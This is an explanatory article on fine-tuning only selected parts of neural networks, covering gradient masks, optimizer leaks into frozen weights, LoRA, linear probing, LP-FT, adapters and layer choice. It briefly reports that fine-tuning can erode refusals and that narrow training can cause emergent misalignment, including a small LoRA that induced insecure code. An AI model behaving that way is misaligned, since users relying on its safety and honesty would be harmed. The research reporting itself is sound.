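# Training Only Selected Parts of a Neural Network to Change Chosen Behaviours

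## What does it mean to confine a training change to one behaviour?

Selective fine-tuning is a family of methods for changing a trained neural network's behaviour by adjusting only some of its parts. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long first round of training on general text that sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make it answer medical questions better or flatter its users less. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Since the same weights take part in many behaviours, a change meant for one of them (the target behaviour) often affects others. Selective methods try to prevent this by freezing chosen weights, which keeps them fixed while the rest are trained, or by limiting in some other way what training can change.

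The most familiar side effect of full fine-tuning is forgetting. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, at a deliberately harsh learning rate. The model's accuracy on the worst of three older multiple-choice tests fell from 0.577 to 0.263, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's refusals of dangerous requests, even when the new data are harmless. Its effects can spread to behaviour unrelated to the data. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves broadly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian company Gnani.AI, reports a milder case. After a model was rewarded for correct mathematics, tool use and similar tasks, the share of reading questions in Indian languages that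 it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because no reward depended on the language of the answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, write the goal as a sum of two terms:

minimise L_target(θ) + λ · L_keep(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and a loss L is a number that falls as the outputs get closer to the desired ones. L_target is the average loss on examples of the new behaviour. L_keep is the average loss on examples where the model should go on answering as it did before. The number λ, zero or larger, sets how much damage to old behaviour is acceptable for a given gain on the target. The weakness is that L_keep protects only the behaviours somebody thought to include in its dataset, and nobody can list everything a language model does. Freezing some of the weights is attractive because it might protect the unlisted behaviours as well.

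### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the common LLaMA design, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

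Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, the value matrix extracts what to copy from it, and the output matrix writes the result back into the stream. The layer also has a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. An MLP neuron, in the usage of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), is one hidden unit in the middle of that block: it computes a single number from the stream, and this number scales a fixed vector that the block adds back. After the last layer comes the output head, a matrix that turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with attention heads.)

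According to a proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which heads and MLPs communicate across layers and positions. Any later component may therefore read what an earlier one writes, which makes it hard to confine a training change to one behaviour.

### The masked step

Training proceeds in small steps. The training program measures the loss on a batch of examples and computes the gradient g, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. It then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

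θ ← θ − η g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To confine the update, the developer multiplies the gradient by a mask m, a set of zeros and ones with one entry per weight:

θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ g)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A weight stays fixed where m is zero and trains as usual where m is one. A mask can cover a whole layer or select single weights. To select an attention head, it has to cover slices of matrices, since the heads in a layer usually share the same large matrices. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes a head's slices as certain rows of the query, key and value matrices and certain columns of the output matrix.

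*REPAIR* (2025), a paper on editing trained models, proves that a masked step is never longer than the full one. This limits how far the weights move but doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour, as a network with just three weights can show.

### Frozen weights and unfrozen behaviour

Suppose a hidden unit computes h = w·x from an input x, and two outputs are computed from h, A = u·h and B = v·h. If x = 1, w = 1, u = 2 and v = 3, then A = 2 and B = 3. A developer wants to raise A to 4 without changing B.

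| Weight that trains | w | u | v | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| w only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| u only | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Training only w corrects A but also doubles B, even though v stays fixed, whereas training only u corrects A and leaves B unchanged. Full fine-tuning at first relies more on w, the weight that also affects B. With the loss ½(A − 4)², the initial gradient is −4 for w and −2 for u, so the first step moves the shared weight twice as far as the private one.

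The retention term does not make up for a badly chosen mask. If only w is trainable, and the loss on B is ½(B − 3)² with λ = 1, the best value is w = 17/13, which gives A ≈ 2.6 and B ≈ 3.9, so both outputs miss their targets. If u is trainable instead, the same objective can reach zero.

The good outcome for u requires that nothing downstream of A feeds back into B. A transformer doesn't guarantee this, because later layers take their input from the same stream. Aguilar calls a frozen set of units "exposed" when trainable parts can still alter its inputs, and tested how much this matters in VGG-8, a small image network that had learned 20 classes of picture and now had to learn house-number digits. When Aguilar froze 70% of the units, chosen by how much they contributed, and cut every connection into them from trainable units, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on its old task, compared with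 32.6% after gentle full fine-tuning. When Aguilar left those connections in place, freezing the chosen units preserved less of the old task than freezing a random selection.

In a transformer, trained parts can still affect frozen ones through the residual stream. Freezing all the attention weights of Qwen3-1.7B raised retention only from 0.263 to 0.356, well below the original 0.577. Even freezing every original weight does not by itself ensure that existing abilities are preserved. Aguilar taught DINOv3, a vision transformer, to recognise three-dimensional point clouds by adding new parameters to the frozen network in two different ways. Extra feed-forward units left its image accuracy at 0.725, compared with 0.728 before training, while a bottleneck adapter (a small trained module inserted between the existing parts) with the same number of parameters left it at 0.373.

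### Traps in the masking itself

So far, the mask has at least kept the unselected weights fixed. In practice it may fail to do even that, because training programs usually pass the gradient to an optimizer, which transforms it before updating the weights.

Weight decay is the most common way for supposedly frozen weights to change. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to discourage large values. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), applies this shrinkage separately from the gradient. It subtracts η·κ·θ from each weight θ, where η is the learning rate and κ is the decay coefficient, so a weight shrinks even when its gradient is zero. Raj and colleagues had this problem when they added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to a model's vocabulary and meant to train only the new rows of the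 embedding and output matrices. Over 8,000 steps, the "frozen" rows drifted by about 4%, and accuracy on HellaSwag, an English test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, dropped from the original model's 79.0% to 34.0%, where guessing gives 25%. The drift is about the size one should expect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical κ, and at the run's peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴ that removes one part in 100,000 per step, or nearly 8% over 8,000 steps if the rate never falls.

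Momentum can also change weights that are meant to stay frozen. Adam-type optimizers keep running averages of past gradients and use them to update the weights. In an example from the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a weight with a gradient of exactly zero still moves from −2.6148 to −3.1908. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimizer takes a step when the gradient is zero but skips the weight when there is no gradient at all. Developers who freeze a whole matrix can therefore remove its gradient, but those who freeze only some of its entries have to use a mask that sets their gradients to zero. If the mask is in place from the first step, the averages for the frozen entries also stay at zero, so momentum is mainly a problem when developers add or change a mask partway through training.

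Muon, a newer optimizer, poses a further problem because it orthogonalises the momentum of an entire matrix at once, which mixes the entries (*NorMuon*, 2025). Rows or columns that are all zero stay zero, but scattered zeros generally do not, so weights meant to be frozen can change. The reliable fix is to save the frozen weights and restore them after every step. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) does this with Muon. Raj and colleagues did it with AdamW and checked bit by bit that the frozen rows had not changed.

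Even with the leak closed and the backbone frozen, training the new rows on Indian languages alone brought the HellaSwag score back only to 50.0%. All tokens share one probability distribution, so raising the output head's scores for thousands of new tokens lowers the probability of the old ones, even though the old rows are untouched. Mixing in 10% English text restored the score to 79.0%. This text served as data for L_keep in the objective above and repaired damage that the mask could not.

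Other traps come from weights that have more than one user:

- Normalisation layers rescale the stream before a component reads it. In nearly all the open models that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) covers, the attention and MLP blocks each have one such layer in front of them, with a learned gain for every position in the vector. Training those gains alters the input of every head in the layer, selected or not. The rescaling also divides by the overall size of the stream, so a large new contribution shrinks everything else that a frozen component reads. Image networks with batch normalisation have their own version of the problem: a reply in the PyTorch thread *Is it necessary to set BatchNorm to eval mode* confirms that the running statistics go on updating in training mode when the weights are frozen.
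- Tied embeddings use one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that do this, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that do not. In a tied model, training "only the output head" also changes how the model reads its input.
- Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share keys and values. The Gnani.AI model has 32 query heads and only two sets of keys and values, so an update to one set affects sixteen heads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, who trained selected heads to make models less sycophantic, tuned all four matrices of each chosen head in Llama-2-7B and 13B, but only the query and output matrices in Mistral and Llama-2-70B, which use grouped queries.

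### LoRA: few parameters, wide reach

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the best-known way of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, and it is easy to mistake for a way of confining behaviour. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a pretrained weight matrix W frozen and add a trainable product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

h = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than both d and k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

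LoRA adds an update BA to a weight matrix W, and every token's vector x passes through both. The update has no effect only when Ax = 0, which requires x to be at right angles to all the rows of A. *LoRAtorio* (2025), on combining several LoRAs, relies on this condition to argue that an adapter barely affects inputs unlike its training data. Measurements on language models in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) make that look optimistic. The paper splits what LoRA adds into a constant vector, the same for all inputs, and a remainder that varies. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the constant part held 89% of the energy (the average squared length). It kept 85% of the accuracy gain by itself, and the remainder by itself kept 61%. Even a LoRA with random weights pushed different inputs in much the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.84, which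 suggests that the common push comes largely from what the inputs already share inside the model. The paper tested new inputs from the same tasks, so a similar push on unrelated prompts is a natural inference but was not measured.

Shrinking the adapter further does not obviously narrow its effect either. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a rank-1 LoRA on a single matrix in a single layer matched a rank-32 LoRA on every module at making risky economic choices and writing insecure code, but did somewhat worse on two versions of a word game.

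### Where to draw the boundary

Developers have tried drawing the boundary in four places, the coarsest of which is the layer. Hu and colleagues mention training some layers and freezing the others as a simple variant of fine-tuning. In the extreme case, developers freeze the whole network and train a new output head on top.

A developer can draw a finer boundary by finding the components responsible for a behaviour, then training only those and freezing the rest. One way to find them is circuit discovery, a search for the small set of connected components that accounts for the behaviour. A component is an attention head for Chen, Huang and colleagues but a weight matrix in *Navigating by Old Maps*, so training "5% of components" can leave quite different amounts of the network free to change.

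A developer can also confine a change by restricting internal features, which are patterns in the network's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Many weights may train, but the developer penalises or blocks changes to particular features. This directly addresses the fault in the small example because it constrains the value of h, whichever weights produce it.

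Finally, a developer can reserve parameters for a behaviour before the model learns it. In gradient routing, labels on the training examples determine which parameters each example may update, so the mask m changes from one example to the next. The other approaches start with a network in which behaviours may already share parameters. Routing is meant to prevent that sharing as the behaviour is learned, so the developer must control the training run in which this happens.

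## What is preserved when a new head is trained on a frozen network?

The simplest way to confine a change is to leave the whole network alone and train something new on top of it. A developer takes the vector g(x) that the network computes for an input x, adds a small output head that reads it, and trains only that head. When the head is a single linear layer, researchers call this linear probing:

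output = v · g(x) + b

Training changes only v and b. Everything below the head, often called the trunk or backbone, stays frozen. If the developer also keeps the old head, the model's old outputs stay exactly the same on every input, including untested ones. The new head has its own outputs, so unlike the new vocabulary rows in the Gnani.AI model, it doesn't lower the probabilities of the old outputs.

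Training the new head is also unusually predictable. With the usual losses, the problem is convex, so it has no local minima worse than the global minimum. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) notes that separate runs should therefore reach the same solution.

The price is that a linear head can only add up what g(x) already contains in readable form. Linear probes in fact began as a way of measuring this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces them to a 2016 diagnostic technique by Alain and Bengio for finding out what information a linear function can extract from a frozen model's internal states. (Probes can also help to locate the neurons behind a behaviour, which a later section covers.)

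### Rewards, values and classifiers

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which a small linear head turns the language model's final hidden state at the last token into a single number.

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put five such heads on one frozen trunk to score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. They first adapted Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 95,017 pairs of better and worse answers, then froze the adapted models and trained the heads on scores from two other language models. Each head in the 4B version reads 30,720 numbers drawn from six layers, so the five heads together have about 154,000 trainable parameters. A single pass through the trunk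 produces all five scores, and their average ranked answers with a mean accuracy of 66.0% over four benchmarks at 4B and 68.1% at 8B.

Training a reward head doesn't always mean freezing the trunk. *CRISP* (2026), on cultural propriety, adds a randomly initialised reward head to Qwen3, then trains the head and the whole trunk together. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains only the head when it updates its reward model during reinforcement learning, mainly because retraining the full model would take too much compute.

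A value head predicts from a partial answer how well the finished one will score. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a small MLP on the hidden states to decide when a model should abandon a line of reasoning. The reward comes only at the end and is either right or wrong, so the value at any earlier point equals the probability that the final answer will be correct. Every prefix of a finished answer therefore has the same label, and the head can train on all positions at once as a binary classifier. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses temporal-difference learning, which trains the value probe to match its own prediction one step later. The paper's stated reason is that a probe fitted directly to the final reward can rely on fixed properties of the question and ignore how the answer is progressing.

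Classifiers on frozen activations can also be used for monitoring. They can flag misuse with little extra compute because they reuse features the model has already computed, whereas a text-based monitor would need a second language model to read the output. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) attaches a linear head that marks, token by token, names and other entities that the model has probably made up.

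### How a random head damages the trunk

For a long time the more common practice was to attach a randomly initialised head and then train the head and trunk together. This usually gives higher accuracy than linear probing on test data that resemble the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied what happens when the test data differ, training image models on six datasets and testing them on ten shifted ones. They trained one model on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe, and trained another on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings.

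They also tried linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the head alone first and then the whole network. Others had already used it as a rule of thumb.

| Method | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was widest for the sketches, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on the shifted images and linear probing scored 79.7%. Full fine-tuning did better where the shift was tiny. On CIFAR-10.1, a near-replica of the CIFAR-10 training set, it scored 92.3% and linear probing scored 82.7%.

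Kumar and colleagues explained the result with a network of two linear layers. The trunk multiplies the input x by a matrix F to get the features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction, vᵀFx. With squared error and a target y, one training example gives the trunk this gradient:

2 (vᵀFx − y) · v xᵀ

The bracket is the prediction error, which is usually large at first because the head is random, so the trunk receives large updates before the head has learned to predict well. The factor v aligns those updates with the head's random weights, and the factor xᵀ restricts them to the directions spanned by the training inputs. If u is orthogonal to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Fu never change. Training therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of unfamiliar ones, even though both go through the same head.

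A case with two input numbers makes the damage visible. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already produced exactly that sum as the only feature, so F = (1, 1) and the ideal head is v = 1. The training data contain only the input (1, 0), with target 1. The second entry of F then never moves. With very small steps, v² − F₁² also stays constant throughout training (Kumar and colleagues use a general form of this law in their proof), and this determines where training ends up:

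| Head at the start | Final v | Final F | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | (0.55, 1) | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, from linear probing | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer in both of the last two columns is 1. From either bad start, full fine-tuning fits the training example perfectly but gets the unseen input wrong because it distorts a feature that was already ideal. After linear probing, the training error is zero, so the gradient is also zero and fine-tuning leaves the trunk unchanged.

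The general theorem assumes that the shifted data include directions absent from the training data, and it gives a lower bound on full fine-tuning's error on the shifted data. The bound can be positive even when the pretrained features are perfect, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. It grows with the mismatch between the starting head v₀ and the ideal head v*, measured by |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|. Training the head first is meant to reduce this mismatch. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, when the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on data like the training data, because it can improve the features.

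The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features. Linear probing alone already makes no errors in that case, so the argument for adding the fine-tuning stage rests on the experiments.

Those experiments mostly fit the linear model's predictions. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. When they used a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on shifted animal photographs (71% against 66%), as expected if the features need repair. The measurements of the features fit less well. On the same animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the linear model, where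 some features change and others stay still. LP-FT moved both sets about 17 to 19 times less than full fine-tuning did, which is much stronger evidence that the starting head matters.

### What followed

Later work has largely upheld the finding that a trained head protects the trunk, but has disputed how much protection is desirable. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) show that the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct labels at the start of full training limits how far the features can move. A head trained to 100% accuracy nearly closes that gap, so the trunk then barely adapts. This is fine if the features already suit the task. If they are only roughly right, Ren and colleagues advise stopping the head's training early. In their example of an ImageNet model moved to another image dataset, stopping early beat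 both a random head and a fully trained one.

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured more than accuracy. On the sketches, they found the same large drop in accuracy as Kumar and colleagues. Full fine-tuning classified 45.2% of shifted images correctly, against about 80% for both linear probing and LP-FT. But on CIFAR-10, where the features had to change most, full fine-tuning did better on most measures. It classified 74.3% of corrupted images correctly, against 69.2% for LP-FT, and was far better at recognising images that belonged to no known class. LP-FT still had the best average rank overall.

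The experiments in both of those papers used mainly images. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested LP-FT on RoBERTa, a transformer language model, with 13 text classification datasets. LP-FT again changed the features less than full fine-tuning did. A further cause they identified is that linear probing makes the head's weights much larger. On one dataset the norm of the head rose from 0.78 to 31. In their approximation, the change in the features is proportional to that norm and the change in the outputs to its square, so a large head can correct the outputs with little change to the trunk. Large weights also make a model overconfident. On the same dataset, the largest gap between predicted and actual probability was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides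 the outputs by a fitted constant, reduced the gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for full fine-tuning.

LP-FT also makes separate training runs end up more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging several models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found this similarity with the language model BERT. LP-FT is still a standard baseline. For example, *BIRD* (2025) compares against it when transferring robustness from one model to another.

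The same problem has since appeared in robotics, where the new "head" is a sizeable network. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence take a model pretrained on images and text and attach a randomly initialised module that produces smooth motor commands. They report that letting the module's gradients into the trunk slows training and makes the robot worse at following spoken-style instructions, such as which object to pick up. They therefore block those gradients entirely and train the trunk separately to predict the same actions as discrete tokens, so that it still learns about movement.

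In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts of that remedy separately in autonomous driving, varying whether the module's gradients reached the trunk and whether the trunk trained on action tokens. With the tokens, blocking the gradients made little difference to how closely predicted routes matched recorded ones. Without them, letting the gradients through reduced the error by about a quarter. This held even when they trained the new module alone for 100,000 steps first, the same order as in LP-FT. In simulated driving, with both parts training together from the start, letting the gradients through improved progress along the route by about 17% with tokens and 40% without. A new module's gradients can evidently carry both noise and information that the trunk needs, so blocking them is safest when the trunk can get that information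 elsewhere.

### Adapters and side networks

A developer who wants more than a head can offer, but still wants the original weights intact, can insert new modules among the frozen ones. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) introduced the bottleneck adapter for transformers. It takes the vector h at some point in a layer and returns

h + U σ(D h)

where D squeezes the vector into a few dimensions, σ is a simple nonlinear function and U expands the result again. Only D and U train. They start so close to zero that the adapter passes h on almost unchanged, and the network begins training with its pretrained behaviour. Many tasks can share one frozen network, each with its own small set of adapters.

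Side networks leave even the internal computation of the original alone. In *Side-Tuning* (2019), a second network processes the same input and the method blends the two results:

α · base(x) + (1 − α) · side(x)

The base network stays fixed while the side network, which usually starts as a copy of the base, is trained. The weight α sets how much the base contributes to the combined features. At α = 1 the features are those of the frozen base, as in linear probing. At α = 0 they come only from the trained copy, which amounts to full fine-tuning with the original kept in storage.

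Removing the adapters or ignoring the side network recovers the original model exactly. The same is true of LoRA if the developer has kept the matrix product it adds separate from the original weights. A developer can detach a module because its parameters are new. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for these methods, defines the term broadly enough to include training a subset of the original parameters, and in that case a developer can only go back by restoring a saved copy.

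While the modules are attached, however, the combined model differs from the base. Adapters change activations throughout the network, which is how the adapter in Aguilar's DINOv3 experiment caused damage. The intact base is a backup copy and doesn't protect users of the adapted model.

The paper on hallucinated entities describes a detector that can be a linear head alone or a head with LoRA modules in the layers below. The linear head alone cannot affect the text the model writes, so it needs no safeguard. For the LoRA version, the training loss includes a term that penalises changes to the language model's behaviour, for example by measuring how far its word probabilities drift from the original's. With the head alone, one pass through the trunk also yields both the original output and the new score. When the trunk itself is adapted, a system that needs both the original and the adapted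 behaviour generally has to run the network twice or choose between them for each request.

### When the trunk lacks the feature

A new head cannot recover information that the frozen trunk has discarded. If the trunk computes the same vector for two inputs, every head gives them the same output, regardless of its size or how long it trains. A linear head is limited further. For example, if the vector contains two features that are each +1 or −1, no weighted sum of them can express whether they agree, although a small MLP can. Richer heads can therefore extract more from the same trunk. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores the quality of research questions, puts small transformers on top of a frozen language model and reports better results than with MLP heads.

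How much performance drops when the trunk is frozen depends on how close the new task is to what the trunk already does. When Wang and colleagues skipped the LoRA stage and trained their five heads on the original Qwen3 models, the mean score fell only from 66.0% to 64.7% at 4B and from 68.1% to 66.0% at 8B. Pretraining had evidently supplied most of what judging an answer requires. In robot control, by contrast, Driess and colleagues also tried freezing their image-and-text model and training only the new robot-specific parts, and the resulting system scored 0%. Those parts were far larger than a linear head and had access to the trunk's internal features, but the trunk's pretraining had included no robot data.

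## Which layers should be trained and which frozen?

When a new head on a frozen trunk is not enough, a developer has to train some of the original layers, traditionally the last few. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, turned this into a schedule called gradual unfreezing. They pretrained a three-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on Wikipedia articles and then adapted it to classify text. They first trained only the last layer for one epoch (a pass through the data), then unfroze one more layer after each epoch, working downwards until the whole network was training. LP-FT also works in this order but has only two stages, training the head first and then the whole network.

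Howard and Ruder's reasoning came from image networks, where Yosinski and colleagues reported in 2014 that features go from general in the first layers to task-specific in the last. Early layers of an image network typically detect edges and textures, which almost any visual task needs, so it seemed safest to train them last and change them least. Howard and Ruder also gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above it.

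Gradual unfreezing did little by itself. Compared with full fine-tuning, it reduced the error on film reviews from 6.87% to 6.37% and did not change the error on two other datasets. The larger gains came from combining it with the adjusted learning rates. Training only the last layer could work very poorly. On a small dataset of questions classified by type, it got 16.09% wrong, compared with 13.36% for a classifier trained from scratch. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the transformer T5, gradual unfreezing did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on every task, though it made training somewhat faster.

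### Matching the block to the change

Starting with the layers nearest the output makes sense if that is where the new task differs from the old one. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested cases where the difference lies elsewhere. They trained image networks on a large dataset, then fine-tuned them on a small one that differed in a known way, training one block of layers at a time and freezing the rest.

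In some of the new datasets, the input had changed because the images were blurred or noisy. In others, the features had changed because a class such as "vegetables" now contained different vegetables. In the rest, the relation between features and labels had changed. The simplest example of this is CIFAR-Flip, which renumbers every label y as 9 − y.

| Dataset | What changed | Best block | Best block alone | Full fine-tuning | Auto-RGN |
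|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | First | 82.8% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-C | Input | First | 51.6% | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| Living-17 | Features | Middle | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | Features | Middle | 81.2% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds | Labels | Last layer | 89.9% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | Labels | Last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

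Auto-RGN is an automatic method described below. Training only the best single block beat full fine-tuning every time, by 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Gradual unfreezing from the top scored below full fine-tuning on all seven datasets.

A two-layer network shows why it matters where the change occurs. Let the output be v · φ(Bx), where φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input changes sign, replacing B with −B repairs the network completely. But if B is frozen, hidden units that used to be positive are now all zero, and no choice of v can recover the lost information. If the labels change sign instead, replacing v with −v repairs the network. But if v is frozen and all its entries are positive, the output can never be negative, whatever B becomes.

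This is compatible with the finding of Kumar and colleagues that full fine-tuning can damage the early layers, because their heads were new and random, whereas those of Lee and colleagues had already learned the task. A head that is already good needs protection. Lee and colleagues prove that, in a linear network with few target examples, training only the first layer can reach zero error while full fine-tuning can't. Full fine-tuning also adjusts the head to fit the new examples, which worsens its predictions for familiar inputs missing from the small dataset.

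They then damaged one block of a trained network at a time with random noise and retrained each block separately. Retraining the damaged block restored accuracy to about 92%, while retraining a different block could leave it as low as 27%. The one exception was noise in the last layer, where retraining the block before it worked just as well (92.0%, against 91.8% for the last layer itself). Good results from training a block therefore don't prove that the fault was there. When that earlier block was damaged instead, retraining the last layer reached only 62.0%.

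Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Auto-RGN needs only one run in total. For each weight matrix or bias vector, it divides the size of the gradient by the size of the weights:

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

At every epoch it rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate by them, so it trains some layers more slowly rather than strictly freezing them. It never did worse than full fine-tuning, but usually did worse than training only the best block. Another criterion, which froze layers whose gradients varied too much between examples, reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

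The pattern also appeared in a vision transformer. For tissue images from different hospitals, training only the embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for training all layers. For satellite images, training the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers. These experiments measured accuracy on the new data and did not test whether the model kept its old abilities. On CIFAR-C, the advantage over full fine-tuning also shrank as the new dataset grew.

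### Conflicting results in language models

This scheme is harder to apply to language models, because learning mathematics or a new tone is not obviously a change in the input, the features or the labels. The layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes most are not always the best ones to train. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the original and fine-tuned versions of several open models and found the largest changes in the final layers. But when they put LoRA only on a middle segment of OLMo2-7B, the model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for LoRA on every layer. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers gave worse results.

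Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, select layers by a different measure and also test how well the model retains other abilities. They compare the vector that enters each layer with the one that leaves it, and place LoRA only in layers that change its direction substantially. This comparison requires no gradients, but it closely tracks a gradient-based measure of how sensitive the model's answers are to each layer's weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA on all layers raised the average mathematics score from 55.0% to 65.8% but cut commonsense reasoning from 59.1% to 43.8%. LoRA on the selected layers reached 66.9% in mathematics and 58.1% in commonsense reasoning. Penalising movement away from the original weights, a common remedy for forgetting, reached 65.2% and 52.5%.

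That is strong evidence that the choice of layers can affect retention, although training fewer layers may explain some of the benefit. It is hard to reconcile with the advice to train the middle layers, because the sensitivity measure was highest in the early layers and rose again in the last ones. The method should therefore tend to favour the two ends of the network, where Zhao and colleagues got their worst results. The two papers used different models and ways of choosing layers, so neither result establishes which layers to train in the other's setting.

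Other rankings suggest that no fixed list of layers will work for every task. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) ranks layers by path patching, a relative of activation patching that follows an effect along particular connections. The first 10–15% of layers ranked highly in all the model families tested, but the importance of layers 30–60% of the way up the network varied most between tasks. In *GRASS* (2026), which uses gradient size as Auto-RGN does, the ranking differed between datasets and kept changing during training. A ranking made once, before training, may therefore soon be out of date. Selecting layers once can still be worthwhile because it shortens training. *Aletheia* (2026) trains LoRA on the half of the layers with the largest gradients and finishes 15–28% sooner.

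### Which layers control the output language?

A narrower behaviour might be easier to locate in particular layers. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer a question correctly but in the wrong language. Qwen-3-32B did this constantly when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language.

Tamo and colleagues used two measurements to find the layers that determine the output language. The first was the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there, to estimate roughly which word the model would produce. They ran a language identifier on those words. For the second, they gave the model the same prompt in English and in another language, averaged the vectors over all tokens and compared the two averages at every layer. In Qwen-3-32B, the averages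 stayed very similar from layer 6 to layer 55, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 for Spanish and French. After layer 55 they began to diverge, and the intended language started to overtake English in the logit lens. Tamo and colleagues concluded that early layers bring languages into a shared form, middle layers do the reasoning and late layers choose the language.

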